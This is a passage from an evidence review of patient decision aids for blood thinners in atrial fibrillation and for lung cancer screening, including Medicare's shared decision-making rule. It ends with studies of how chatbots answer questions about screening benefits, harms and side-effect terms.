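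Patients who prepared at home arrived knowing more, but their clinicians did not involve them much more than usual. The designers of Statin Choice had feared this when they dropped their plan for an electronic aid. Patients who had the patient aid were more involved and had less decisional conflict when their clinicians also used the in-visit aid. If clinicians were already using the in-visit aid, adding the patient aid made little difference to any of the three outcomes.

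The involvement score somewhat favours the in-visit aid because it measures what clinicians do during the visit, and Ozanne and colleagues acknowledge that the aid's advantage on this score is unsurprising. The observers could also see which visits included the aid, which may have made them score those visits more generously. Decisional conflict is a fairer comparison of the two aids. The in-visit aid was 3.2 points better on that measure, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.06).

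The knowledge gain was modest, roughly half a question out of seven. Patients did not have much room to improve, since 71% had already been on a blood thinner for more than 60 days and were deciding whether to continue or change. Most patients were white and had a college degree, and people who dislike computers may have stayed away from a trial of online aids. After randomisation, the researchers excluded patients who turned out to be ineligible, missed the visit or withdrew. This removed 12% of those assigned both aids and 5% of those assigned usual care, which could have biased the comparison.

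### What they chose, and how long it took

Average visit length ranged from 20.3 to 21.6 minutes across the four groups, and the differences were not statistically significant. The in-visit aid seems to have added about a minute.

The aids did not clearly change what patients chose. Among visits with a recorded choice, between 83% and 86% of patients in every group chose warfarin or one of the newer drugs. The table of treatments shows slightly more use of the newer drugs with both aids (70%) than with usual care (64%), but clinicians in the usual-care group also more often had no discussion of the drugs or left the question blank (15% compared with 9%).

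This lack of change does not show that the aids failed. Most of these patients were well above the treatment threshold and already taking the drug, so most would probably continue once they understood the numbers. Patients may also have gone along with their doctor regardless of what they learned from the aid. We can't tell from the trial which explanation is right, because the researchers did not check whether each person's choice matched what mattered to them.

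More worryingly, when clinicians and patients each reported which treatment they had settled on, their answers agreed only 76% to 78% of the time in every group. Neither aid improved this. If nearly a quarter of patients leave with a different idea of the decision from their clinician's, ending the visit by stating the plan aloud might help as much as a better icon array.

### The earlier trial of an in-visit tool

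Some of the same researchers had already tested Anticoagulation Choice, an aid used during the visit, in the SDM4AFib trial. *Assessment of Shared Decision-making for Stroke Prevention in Patients With Atrial Fibrillation* (Kunneman, Branda and colleagues, 2020) reports the results for 922 patients in clinics, emergency departments and hospital wards. The tool shows a patient's risk of stroke over one or five years, with and without treatment, on a picture of 100 people. It then compares the drugs on issues patients tend to care about, such as cost, diet and blood tests.

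The trial's researchers randomised each visit, so the same clinician could use the tool with one patient and not with the next. The involvement score was 4.2 points higher with the tool (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 5.6), about a third of the gain from the in-visit aid in STEP-UP AF. Knowledge and decisional conflict hardly differed between the groups, and even without the tool, knowledge was good and conflict was low. Visits averaged 32 minutes with the tool and 31 without, a difference that could be due to chance. About 86% of all patients chose to start or continue a blood thinner, and the tool made no significant difference to the choice.

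In SDM4AFib, clinicians were satisfied with 88% of the conversations that included the tool and 62% of those that did not, but patients in the two groups were about equally likely to recommend the way their visit had gone. In STEP-UP AF, clinicians who used the in-visit aid were no more satisfied than those who did not. The SDM4AFib clinicians may have been more enthusiastic because many of them had conversations both with and without the tool and could compare them.

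The tool did little to teach patients their own risk. When patients were asked how many of 100 people like them would have a stroke in the next year, only 11% of those who had used the tool came within 30% of the correct figure, compared with 9% of those who had not. For someone with a 4% risk, any answer from about 3 to 5 would have counted. The patients who used the tool had just seen their risk as a picture with a clear denominator, as research on formats recommends. They may have remembered the gist but forgotten the number, as many of the women did after reading about tamoxifen.

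The tool also didn't often lead clinicians to start with what mattered most to the patient. The discussion turned first to the patient's top priority in only 53 of 419 recorded visits in the tool group (13%), though that was still better than the 7% without the tool.

Noseworthy, Branda and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Shared Decision-Making for Stroke Prevention on Treatment Adherence*, checked medical and pharmacy records ten months later. They had hoped that patients who took part in the decision would be more likely to stick to it. Of the patients with a prescription, 78% in the tool group and 81% in the other group had filled it. Patients on the newer drugs had enough tablets for 74% of days in the tool group and 72% in the other. Strokes, major bleeds or deaths affected 13% of patients in the tool group and 14% in the other, but there were too few of these events to rule out a modest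 difference.

Some of the enthusiasm for shared decision-making comes from concern that too few patients take blood thinners. Ozanne and colleagues cite research in which up to half of patients with a prescription never started, and 30% to 50% of those who started stopped within a year. Noseworthy and colleagues conclude that guideline panels may need to weaken their recommendation of shared decision-making if its main purpose is to get more people to take the drugs. The argument that shared decision-making respects patients doesn't depend on how many prescriptions they fill.

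### Older aids for the same decision

Aids for this choice go back to 1999, when Canadian researchers tested an audio booklet with a personal worksheet. *Systematic Review of Patient Decision Aids for Stroke Prevention Therapy* (Baers, Adekanye and colleagues, 2022) covered eight studies with 2,153 participants, including SDM4AFib. Each study tested a different aid, and patients used three of the aids during the visit and five outside it. All eight aids improved knowledge. Of the six studies that the reviewers counted as measuring decisional conflict, four found a reduction. The aids had no consistent effect on whether people started a blood thinner.

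The reviewers conclude that aids seemed to improve adherence in the two studies that looked at it. But their table shows that in one of these, the 1999 trial, six patients who used the aid had changed their treatment plan after six months, compared with nine of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.44).

Many of these aids are also out of date. Five of the eight offered aspirin as an option, but the US guideline now classes aspirin as harmful when given instead of a blood thinner to people who could take one. Only three included all the newer drugs. A printed aid can stay in a clinic for years after the evidence changes.

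Decision aids can also be too long. The cardiologist Bogle describes showing patients the 36-page aid that NICE published with its guideline and finding that it overwhelmed them. Much of it covered combinations of stroke and bleeding risk that did not apply to the person reading it. Unlike a paper aid, software can leave those out. The leaflets and videos for lung cancer screening avoid the problem by being very short.

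Physician's Weekly, a medical news outlet, reports on a study in which clinicians were trained to use an aid called IDeA, but each used it differently. Patients knew more about their stroke risk afterwards, but their choices did not match their values significantly better. They also said they would have preferred to see the aid sooner after their diagnosis.

### The wider evidence

The Cochrane review of 209 trials that earlier sections have drawn on, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*, covers far more than atrial fibrillation. Its main results are these:

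| Outcome | With an aid, compared with usual care (95% confidence interval) | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, out of 100 | 11.9 points higher (10.6 to 13.2) | 107 |
| Informed choice that matches the person's values | 1.75 times as likely (1.44 to 2.13) | 21 |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as likely (0.59 to 0.88) | 21 |
| Regret about the decision | No clear difference: 1.2 points lower (3.1 lower to 0.6 higher) | 22 |
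| Length of visit, aid used beforehand | No clear difference: 3.0 minutes shorter (7.8 shorter to 1.9 longer) | 5 |
| Length of visit, aid used during it | 1.5 minutes longer (0.8 to 2.2) | 8 |

The second row matters most to anyone who wants the decision to remain the patient's own. Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions* reports only moderate confidence in that row's figure because few of the trials measured the outcome.

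"Usual care" meant different things in these trials. Some people in the comparison groups received general information or a guideline summary, while others got material on an unrelated topic or nothing. An aid that raises knowledge by 12 points compared with nothing might do little better than a good ordinary leaflet, and the same applies to chatbots.

The quality of the trials is also hard to judge. The reports of 161 trials did not make clear whether participants and staff knew who had received the aid, and in 100 trials the reviewers could not tell whether the researchers had left out unfavourable results. The reviewers rated 34 trials at high risk of bias on at least one count. Poor reporting doesn't prove that a trial was badly run, and the knowledge gain is so consistent that bias is unlikely to explain all of it. Bias is more likely to have affected the results for decisional conflict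 and regret, because people who know they received the aid may give more favourable answers.

The ten-month results from SDM4AFib are disappointing but valuable, because the review has so little evidence on whether people stick with their choice. The review's search ended in March 2022, before STEP-UP AF had finished.

### Where to spend the minutes

Only 13 of the 209 trials contributed to the figures on visit length. The five that tested aids used before the visit had just 420 participants in total, and the confidence interval runs from nearly eight minutes saved to two minutes added, so the finding of "no difference" is imprecise. The estimate for aids used during the visit is more certain, and it is consistent with both atrial fibrillation trials, in which the aids added about one minute.

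An extra minute and a half is short for a decision about years of treatment, but it would add half an hour to the day of a doctor who used an aid with each of 20 patients. Kunneman and colleagues think it may be premature to require such tools for everyone, and suggest testing them on patients who find the decision difficult. These include people at low to intermediate risk of stroke, those whose warfarin dose is hard to keep right, and those who can't afford the newer drugs. The time would be better spent on the 68-year-old than on the other invented man.

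An aid before the visit uses the patient's time rather than the doctor's. It suits facts that people need to go over slowly, because at home they can reread a page or look up a word without feeling rushed. A chatbot at home has the same strengths and probably the same weakness, since even a well-prepared patient depends on the doctor to start the discussion. The chatbot could ask before the visit what worries the patient most, such as a stroke, a bleed, the cost or the blood tests, and put the answer at the top of a short note for the doctor. Neither trial tested this, but it would address the problem in SDM4AFib, where seven in eight conversations began with something else.

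## Lung cancer screening: a conversation required by law

Clinicians in the atrial fibrillation trials used decision aids because they had joined a study, but for lung cancer screening a public insurer requires them. Screening uses a low-dose CT scan, a detailed X-ray picture of the chest, which older people who have smoked heavily can have every year. Since February 2015, Medicare, the US public insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over, has paid for these scans only if the patient first has a shared decision-making visit that includes a decision aid. Medicare requires this for no other preventive screening test, according to *Provider and patient perspectives to improve lung cancer screening* (Martinez, Stults and Li, 2022). A doctor can still order a scan without the visit, but the scan then doesn't meet Medicare's conditions for payment.

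### What the rule asks for

The present terms took effect on 10 February 2022 and appear in CMS's *Lung Cancer Screening with Low Dose Computed Tomography (LDCT)* (2022). CMS, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, is the agency that runs Medicare. It covers people who:

- are 50 to 77 years old and have no symptoms of lung cancer
- smoke now, or gave up within the past 15 years
- have at least 20 pack-years of smoking, where one pack-year means 20 cigarettes a day for a year

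Someone who smoked ten cigarettes a day for 40 years just qualifies.

The visit must include a check that the patient is eligible, a discussion of the decision using at least one decision aid, and a talk about quitting smoking or staying off it. It must also cover the patient's other illnesses, their willingness to go through diagnosis and treatment, and the importance of coming back every year. The last requirement fits poorly with the others, because it assumes that a patient who is still deciding will say yes. The visit is required only before the first scan, according to Noridian's *Lung Cancer Screening*, guidance from a company that handles Medicare claims. It can also take place remotely.

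The original rule covered people aged 55 and over with at least 30 pack-years of smoking. In 2022, CMS widened eligibility and loosened the conditions for the conversation. Health educators and other staff can now lead it, which previously required a doctor or someone such as a nurse practitioner. CMS also dropped its list of what the aid must contain, which had included overdiagnosis, false alarms and radiation. CMS argues in its decision memo, *Screening for Lung Cancer with Low Dose Computed Tomography (LDCT)*, that screening is no longer new and that the change would cut paperwork. An aid that never mentions overdiagnosis now seems to satisfy the rule's wording, and arguably so does a chatbot that never mentions it.

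### What screening does for 1,000 people

Much of the evidence comes from the National Lung Screening Trial, which randomly assigned more than 53,000 current and former heavy smokers to three yearly CT scans or three yearly chest X-rays. NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, reports that over a median of 6.5 years, 1.33% of the CT group died of lung cancer, compared with 1.66% of the X-ray group. That is about three fewer lung cancer deaths per 1,000 people, a relative reduction of 20%.

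*Lung Cancer–Related Mortality and the Impact of Low-Dose Computed Tomography Screening* (Werner and Epling, 2023) summarises a Cochrane review that found a slightly larger benefit, one death avoided over almost nine years for every 226 people screened. The rarer harms in the table below come from *Benefits and Harms of Lung Cancer Screening* (2019), a leaflet from IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer agency, and from *What is the balance of benefits and harms for lung cancer screening* (Bradley, Shinkins and Kennedy, 2021).

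| Of 1,000 people who have CT screening | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid dying of lung cancer | 3 to 4 | NEJM Clinician; Werner and Epling |
| Unnecessary invasive tests, such as a biopsy | About 36 | Werner and Epling |
| Have a major complication from a procedure, without having lung cancer | 0.4 | IARC |
| Die within 60 days of a procedure, without having lung cancer | 0.2 | IARC |
| Die because of the radiation, over 10 to 20 years | 0.4 | Bradley and colleagues |

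The figure of 36 per 1,000 is uncertain. Werner and Epling report 363 unnecessary invasive tests per 10,000 people, which is about 36 per 1,000, but they also give a number needed to harm of 44, which would mean about 23 per 1,000. Perhaps the lower figure subtracts the tests that people in the comparison groups had.

Many more people have to come back for another scan. In the US trial, 23.3% of CT scans were false positives, because radiologists counted all but the smallest spots on the lung as positive. Radiologists now check many of these spots with a repeat scan before calling them positive. In NELSON, a Dutch and Belgian trial that took this approach, nearly 10% of scans led to a repeat scan three or four months later, and only 1.2% were false positives.

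As with mammograms, estimates of overdiagnosis depend on how long researchers follow participants. Bradley and colleagues report that 18.5% of the cancers found by CT in the US trial were estimated to be overdiagnosed after six years, but only 3.1% after twelve. If scans found cancer in 25 of 1,000 people, that would mean about five overdiagnosed people by the first estimate and fewer than one by the second. The trial also showed a 6.7% reduction in deaths from all causes at first, but the reduction was no longer statistically significant after twelve years.

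By the Cochrane figures, screening leads to about eight unnecessary invasive tests for each death it prevents. Many healthy people who have smoked heavily for years would accept that. But for someone with severe lung disease, a biopsy is dangerous and surgery may be impossible, so screening is riskier and less beneficial.

Lighter smokers also have less to gain. The US trial enrolled only people with at least 30 pack-years. Some European trials included lighter smokers, but CMS found no separate results for them. If their risk of dying from lung cancer is half that of the US trial's participants and screening lowers it by the same 20%, fewer than two in 1,000 avoid a lung cancer death, while repeat scans are probably about as common. The conversation therefore matters more for lighter smokers, but CMS relaxed the requirements for it at the same time as it extended coverage to them.

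### Fifty-nine seconds

Researchers searched a database of more than 135,000 recorded US consultations for conversations about starting lung screening, held between April 2014 and March 2018. They found 14, involving ten doctors. On average, doctor and patient spent 59 seconds on screening in a 13-minute visit, and the longest discussion took 2 minutes 19 seconds. Every doctor recommended the scan, but none mentioned overdiagnosis or adequately explained false alarms, and the recordings contained no sign of a decision aid.

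Observers gave the conversations an average of 6 out of 100 for involving the patient, compared with an average of 23 across 29 earlier studies of other medical decisions. One doctor mentioned that Medicare was now paying for the scans, offered to schedule one and moved on to a pneumonia vaccine. Even in the highest-scoring conversation, which got 17, the doctor seemed to describe the scan as something people have once in a lifetime, not every year.

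The study covered only 14 conversations, all with white patients, and some of the recordings may be older than the rule. None of the seven conversations with Medicare patients met Medicare's requirements, though the researchers didn't know whether Medicare later paid for a scan. Thirteen of the 14 patients had come about a condition they already had, which helps explain the haste.

Doctors and patients remember these conversations differently. Martinez and colleagues interviewed ten clinicians and 30 patients at a large health system in northern California in 2019 and 2020. All ten clinicians said they practised shared decision-making about lung screening, and one said it took "around, you know, five minutes". None of the patients recalled such a discussion, and most said they had talked only a little about risks and benefits. Eight of the 30 had never had a scan ordered, so they may have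 had nothing to recall. The others may have forgotten a real conversation, or not recognised it as shared decision-making. But one doctor admitted that patients probably did not understand all the pros and cons.

Half the patients felt strongly that their doctor's recommendation mattered most in the decision. Patients and doctors both liked the idea of a handout. Patients wanted it before the visit, but doctors worried that this would make people anxious and preferred to include it in the summary patients take home, by which time many would already have agreed to the scan.

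Most people who might be eligible for lung screening don't report discussing it with a clinician. Williamson, Brymwitt and colleagues (2025), in *Patient–clinician discussions on lung cancer screening in the United States*, used a national survey of adults in the right age range who smoked or used to smoke. The share who reported a discussion in the past year was 12.3% in 2017, 13.8% in 2020 and 9.4% in 2022. These figures understate how often eligible people have the conversation, because the survey didn't ask about pack-years or how long ago people had quit. The fall in 2022 is also hard to interpret because that year's survey asked about a "low-dose CT" scan instead of any test for lung cancer, and some people may have had the conversation without learning the name of the scan.

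### Protection or obstacle?

When CMS revised the rule, it invited public comments. Volk, Maki and Rogova (2026), in *The Counseling and Shared Decision-Making Visit for Lung Cancer Screening*, analysed the 91 comments on shared decision-making. Some commenters wanted CMS to drop the requirement, some wanted it to encourage the conversation without requiring it, and others wanted to keep the requirement with less paperwork. Opponents objected that the visit stops people from starting screening, burdens clinicians, is too complicated, and has no equivalent for other cancers. The American College of Radiology and its allies were among those who asked CMS to remove the requirement because they saw it as a potential barrier (their letter is summarised in ACR, 2021).

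The worry behind these objections is serious, because a form that kept many eligible people from being scanned would do real harm. Martinez and colleagues cite estimates that only 3.9% to 7.3% of eligible Americans had ever had a scan as of 2020. If a million more eligible people had three scans each, about 3,000 would avoid dying of lung cancer, based on the US trial's figures.

However, Volk and colleagues found that the objections lacked relevant evidence, and other figures suggest that the rule is not the main obstacle. In an earlier round of the national survey, only 10.4% of potentially eligible people reported a discussion in 2014, the year before the rule began. Screening rates also varied from 1.0% in California to 17.8% in Massachusetts under the same Medicare rule. The rule may still deter some doctors, but something else must account for most of that gap. Critics also complain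 that other cancers have no such requirement, but this could equally be a reason to introduce one for mammograms.

Some supporters of shared decision-making feared instead that people would see the revised terms as lowering standards and that poorer decisions would follow. AJMC's *recommendations to safeguard quality shared decision making for lung cancer screening* (2022) describes an article in which an international group raised this concern. The recordings suggest that standards were already low under the stricter wording. When a doctor mentions the scan for a minute and writes "shared decision-making" in the notes, this doesn't protect the patient's choice and probably doesn't delay the scan much.

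Where the conversation happens may matter more than the wording of the rule. In one primary care practice, half of the eligible patients who watched a video decision aid wanted screening. At a specialist screening programme that also gave patients an aid, 95% chose screening. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but patients whose doctor has sent them to a screening clinic could easily assume that the decision is already made. Having health educators lead the visit helps only if it takes place before the referral.

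### A 27-hour day

Lung screening is one of many topics that guidelines recommend family doctors discuss with patients. MDedge, a medical news outlet, cites an estimate that a US primary care doctor with a typical list of adult patients would need 27 hours a day to follow every recommendation for preventive, chronic and acute care. Doctors therefore have to leave things out. Johansson, a Swedish family doctor and researcher, argues that without guidance they will choose what to leave out inconsistently and often badly.

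Johansson, Guyatt and Montori (2023), in *Guidelines should consider clinicians’ time needed to treat*, propose that guideline panels count this time before they recommend anything. Montori also led the design of Statin Choice. Their measure, time needed to treat, is the clinician time it takes to improve the outcome for one person. For a ten-minute conversation about lung screening, with one death avoided for every 320 people screened in the US trial, the sum is:

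10 minutes × 320 people = 3,200 minutes, or about 53 hours for each death avoided

This leaves out the time for follow-up scans, phone calls about results and biopsies, so the true cost is higher.

A panel can also work out how much of a clinician's year a recommendation would use. The method, described in Akademiliv (2023), a Swedish university news site, is to multiply the minutes per patient by the number of eligible patients, then divide by the staff time available. For a hypothetical doctor with 100 eligible patients and 1,500 hours a year for seeing people, ten-minute conversations would take 1,000 of her 90,000 minutes, or 1.1%, and the rule requires the conversation only once per patient. That is a small share, but 30 recommendations that each took as much time would use a third of her time with patients.

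Deaths avoided are the wrong measure of the conversation itself, though. If doctors cut the conversation to 59 seconds and just as many people were screened, the time needed to avoid one death would fall from 53 hours to about five. By that measure, the hurried doctors in the recordings were ten times as efficient, but they saved the time by leaving out the harms. The measure also doesn't count it as a success when a patient understands the scan and turns it down.

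A panel could count informed choices instead. In an invented example, 20 of 100 patients make an informed choice after a one-minute mention and 50 do so after ten minutes. The extra nine minutes per patient total 900 minutes for 30 more informed choices, or 30 minutes each. If patients watched a video at home first, and three minutes with the doctor then worked just as well, each additional informed choice would take under seven more minutes of the doctor's time. It therefore matters whether a short tool can do most of the explaining.

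### A booklet, a leaflet and a video

Australian researchers tested three such tools for their country's national lung screening programme. *Informed choice for lung cancer screening* reports their online trial with 715 people eligible for the programme. A computer assigned each person to one tool, and participants then answered questions about their knowledge, attitudes and plans.

| Tool | People | Made an informed choice |
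|---|---|---|
| 16-page booklet | 221 | 67% |
| 2-page leaflet | 252 | 66% |
| 3-minute animated video | 242 | 63% |

The differences could easily be due to chance. Based on the published counts, the booklet could be anywhere from about 5 percentage points worse than the video to about 12 points better, so the trial doesn't prove that the three tools are equal. But it suggests that most of a 16-page booklet adds little to this score. More than 90% of people found the information clear, whichever tool they saw.

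The trial had no group without a tool, so we don't know how many of these people would have made an informed choice anyway. It also measured whether people intended to have the scan, not whether they had it. Almost 80% intended to, but the Australian trial of breast screening information showed that intentions and attendance can differ. People who saw the leaflet had less positive attitudes to screening than those who saw the booklet or video. Shortening a text can change its balance, and a chatbot that condenses a long guideline into four sentences could shift opinions in the same way.

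### Preparing patients before they see the doctor

A video in the waiting room takes none of the doctor's time and can prompt a conversation that would not otherwise have happened. In *LungCARE*, Walsh, Karliner and colleagues (2023) tested this with 66 patients at a San Francisco primary care clinic, randomising by clinician. Patients in the LungCARE group watched a five-minute video on a tablet, then answered questions about whether they wanted screening and what worried them, such as false alarms, biopsies or radiation. The program printed one summary for the patient and another for the doctor. A chatbot could write a similar note before a visit about blood thinners.

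| Outcome | LungCARE | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion of screening in the medical record | 56% | 25% |
| Referral for a scan | 44% | 13% |
| Had the scan within two months | 32% | 13% |
| Knew that scans can give false alarms | 85% | 47% |
| Knowledge questions answered correctly, out of 10 | 6.5 | 5.5 |

The pandemic cut recruitment short, and the groups were not well matched. Half the LungCARE patients had a college degree, compared with 16% of the others, which could explain part of the gap in knowledge. When the researchers also counted discussions that patients remembered but doctors had not recorded, the difference narrowed to 62% versus 38%, which could have been due to chance.

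The quiz also had a fault. According to the published key, patients got a mark for agreeing that screening lowers the chance of developing lung cancer, which is false because a scan only detects cancer. Only 29% of the LungCARE group agreed, compared with 53% of the others, so people who had watched the video seem to have lost marks for answering correctly.

Walsh and colleagues treat the rise in screening as a success. It may well be one, since many of the patients in usual care probably never heard about the scan. But the researchers didn't check whether the patients who had the scan were the ones who wanted it once they understood the harms.

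Text messages can spread the same material over several days. For *Previsit Preparation for Shared Decision-Making in Lung Cancer Screening in Primary Care*, Ito Fukunaga, Wiener and colleagues (2025) posted a paper decision aid to 48 patients with an upcoming appointment, and also texted 29 of them once a day for 14 days. The texts covered who is eligible for screening, its pros and cons, and giving up smoking, and encouraged patients to think of questions for their doctor. The researchers did not assign patients to the two groups at random, and mostly recruited one group after the other.

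Median knowledge scores rose from 4.5 to 6 out of 9 in the group that got texts and stayed at 5 in the group that got only the paper aid, but this difference could be due to chance. Decisional conflict in the paper-only group fell from 37.5 to zero, so these patients felt entirely sure about the decision, though they seemed to understand it no better than before.

After three months, 31% of those who got texts had been scanned, compared with 5% of those who got only paper. By six months the figures were 34% and 26%. The study was too small for either gap to be statistically reliable, but the texts may have made people act sooner without persuading many more to be scanned. The texts did not clearly improve the conversation either. Patients who got them rated it 2 out of 4 for shared decision-making, compared with 3 in the paper-only group, though this difference could also be due to chance.

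Preparation could also settle who is eligible. The doctors whom Martinez and colleagues interviewed found pack-years the hardest part of the rule, because smoking histories in medical records are often missing or wrong. When the LungCARE team checked the smoking histories of 1,079 patients whose records suggested they might qualify, 1,001 did not. An AI system that relied on records alone would offer the scan to many people who shouldn't have it. It could instead ask each patient how much they smoked and when they stopped, and calculate their pack-years before the visit.

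## What chatbots tell people who ask about screening

People who ask a chatbot about screening at home have to think of the questions themselves, whereas the designers of a clinic's software choose the questions it uses to take a smoking history. The chatbot's answer depends heavily on what people ask. *Evaluating evidence-based health information from generative AI using a cross-sectional study* (Rebitschek, Carella and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Mistral's Le Chat. The researchers wrote the questions for the first study, and 300 members of the British public wrote them for the second.

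### Questions written by researchers

The first study covered mammograms and the PSA test, a blood test for signs of prostate cancer. The researchers listed six things people need to know to weigh up a test, and asked about each in three ways, from vague to expert. Four of the six show the pattern:

| What the person needs to know | Vague question | Better question | Expert question |
|---|---|---|---|
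| Size of the benefit | What is the advantage? | What is its probability? | What is the absolute effect? |
| Size of the harm | What is the disadvantage? | What is its probability? | What is the absolute effect? |
| Quality of the evidence | Can you give an estimate? | How reliable is it? | How good are the studies? |
| Meaning of a positive result | What does it mean? | What is the positive predictive value? | The same, with the figures needed to work it out |

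The positive predictive value is the share of people with a positive result who have the disease. In the earlier bowel cancer example, it was 15 out of 315.

Chatbots can answer the same question differently each time, so the researchers asked each chatbot every question 20 times, for a total of 2,160 answers. Raters scored the answers on two checklists without knowing which chatbot had written them.

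The first checklist, MAPPinfo, has 19 items worth two points each, for a maximum of 38. Answers earn points for giving numbers on benefits and harms, using neutral language, and explaining that figures about a group can't predict what will happen to one person. They also earn points for named authors, declared conflicts of interest and suitable graphics, criteria that suit a brochure better than a chatbot.

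The researchers designed the second checklist, ebmNucleus, to focus on the decision itself. Of its 27 points, 18 come from six items worth three points each: which benefits and harms matter to patients, how large the benefit is, how large the harm is, which group of people each chance refers to, how good the evidence is, and what a test result means. An answer gets full marks on the last item only if it gives the positive predictive value, and no marks if it mentions missed cancers but not false alarms.

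All three chatbots gave better answers to better questions. On ebmNucleus, the level of the question explained about three-quarters of the variation in scores, after allowing for differences between the chatbots. On MAPPinfo, it explained about a fifth. But even on the expert questions, ChatGPT and Gemini scored less than half the possible points, and Le Chat did only somewhat better. Someone who knows to ask for an "absolute effect" has probably read about screening before, so the people who most needed the information were likely to get the worst answers.

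### Seven words from the public

For the second study, in October 2024, each person chose breast or prostate screening and could send a chatbot up to four messages. They sent three on average, with a median length of seven words. Without guidance, they got answers that scored about 6.5 out of 38 points on MAPPinfo (17%) and about 3.5 out of 27 on ebmNucleus (13%).

The task partly explains this. The researchers told people to find out about breast or prostate cancer screening, without mentioning mammograms or the PSA test. A broad question can lead a chatbot to describe several tests briefly instead of giving the benefits and harms of one. Rebitschek and colleagues acknowledge that this affected 18 of the 27 points on ebmNucleus. But many people at home probably start with a broad question too.

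People with more education or more experience with chatbots got better information. Those who often used chatbots for health questions got worse information than others with similar education and experience, so practice alone doesn't seem to teach people what to ask. Rebitschek and Wilhelm (2024), in *Study Protocol for a Two-Phase Randomized Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had predicted that people under 30 would do no better than older people, and age made no significant difference.

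Half the participants, chosen at random, also saw a one-sentence reminder, called the OARS rule, of what they needed to know: their "Options", the "Advantages" and "Risks" of each, and "how Steady they are to happen", which presumably means how likely each one is. The reminder improved the answers from all three chatbots, by 0.4 to 0.45 standard deviations on the two checklists. At that size of effect, a random person who saw the reminder would get a better answer than a random person who didn't about six times in ten, compared with five in ten if the reminder did nothing. The answers still fell well short of the standard. People's messages grew by only about one word on average, so many people may have barely changed their questions.

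Rebitschek and colleagues give this as an example of a broad question:

> Tell me about breast cancer screening.

A question that follows the reminder closely might look like this:

> I'm 52 and no one in my family has had breast cancer. What are my options, including no screening? Out of 1,000 women like me who have mammograms for 20 years, how many avoid dying of breast cancer? How many have a false alarm, and how many are treated for a cancer that would never have harmed them? How sure are researchers about each number?

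Few people in a hurry will type that. A woman also needs to have heard of overdiagnosis to ask about needless treatment, and many women haven't. The chatbot could bring it up instead. Rebitschek and colleagues suggest building the OARS rule into a chatbot's own instructions, which would help people who ignore reminders. They caution that full automation could make people less involved in their own decisions. That seems a smaller risk than leaving out the harms, especially if the chatbot also asks people what matters to them.

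Some evidence suggests that giving chatbots set steps to follow helps. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial offered to 5,960 US adults through the Google Health App. It compared a chatbot that had minimal instructions with two that followed set steps to prepare people for a doctor's visit. Independent clinicians rated the structured conversations as more comprehensive, better suited to the patient's health, and about equally safe. People who used the structured chatbots were more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask. But they gave these ratings right after the conversation, and people can feel prepared without understanding much, as the patients who got only a paper aid on lung screening seem to have done. The trial also covered doctor's visits in general, not screening.

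### How bad is 17%?

Official information scores badly too. *Quality Assessment of Official Online Cancer Screening Information Materials in Europe* (Kerschner, Harlfinger and colleagues, 2026) used MAPPinfo to rate 182 official websites and brochures on breast, cervical and bowel screening from 26 countries. The average score was 25.7%. Only 15% of the materials presented the benefits adequately, and only 13% the harms. None disclosed conflicts of interest.

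The two research teams used different raters, so the gap between 17% and 25.7% is only approximate. Still, a woman who left the chatbot for her country's screening website might not have learned much more. Language models also learn from public text, and pages like these would give them few good examples. The best of the official materials scored 78.3%, so a high score is possible.

An easier test produced much better results. In March 2024, Nickel, Ayre and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT, seven questions about breast and prostate screening (*Are AI chatbots concordant with evidence-based cancer screening recommendations?*, 2025). Its answers fully agreed with the US Preventive Services Task Force on 43 of 60 points (72%). Rebitschek and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-3.5, so most of the difference probably comes from the method. The seven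 questions asked directly about benefits and harms, and the scoring checked whether the answers agreed with the Task Force, not how well they presented the numbers.

The errors in that test could have swayed a decision. The three answers on prostate screening covered most of the harms, but none gave the benefits that the Task Force lists, which are fewer deaths from prostate cancer and fewer cancers that spread. When the question came from a 75-year-old woman, only one of seven points about breast screening was fully correct. Some of the least reliable answers therefore went to older people, who have more reason than most to question whether to continue screening.

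### What "common" means in a side-effect warning

A leaflet may also describe the risk of a side effect in words, such as "common" or "rare", and a patient may ask a chatbot what they mean. In March 2025, Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker asked four chatbots simulated patient questions about ten such words (*Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, 2025).

The chatbots often gave no number for how likely a side effect was. ChatGPT-4o gave none 94% of the time, Gemini 2.0 93%, Grok 2.0 76% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 31%. Anxious wording made the odds of getting no number 4.6 times as high, and a severe condition made them 3.3 times as high. Answers to anxious questions were also 69% longer.

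The researchers then instructed the chatbots to give a single percentage every time. This table compares the results with European rules for labelling medicines and with an earlier review of how people understand the words:

| Word | European labelling | People's average estimate | Average of the four chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10% | 4% |
| Uncommon | 0.1% to 1% | 18% | 12% |
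| Common | 1% to 10% | 59% | 36% |
| Very common | 10% or more | 60% | 65% |

The average for "common" combines figures that range from 16.5% for Claude to 65.5% for Gemini, all above the official limit of 10%.

Suppose a leaflet lists serious muscle damage as a "rare" side effect of a statin. Under the European rules, that means at most 1 in 1,000 people. A chatbot that took "rare" to mean 4.2%, the unrounded average, would tell the patient that the risk is 42 in 1,000. That is more than the 25 in 1,000 people whom a statin helps at a 10% baseline risk, so the patient might well refuse the pill because of a misunderstood word. Without the chatbot, the patient might have guessed 10%, so the chatbot's figure would be closer to the true risk but still at least 42 times too high.

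Taking "common" to mean about a third of the time is fine in ordinary conversation but wrong for a medicine leaflet, where the word has a fixed definition. The chatbots' estimates also changed significantly for 33 of the 40 combinations of chatbot and word when the question sounded anxious or the condition was severe, though the label's definition stays the same. A chatbot should give the official range for the word, then the rate for the particular drug if it has one, and how many people on a placebo had the same symptom.

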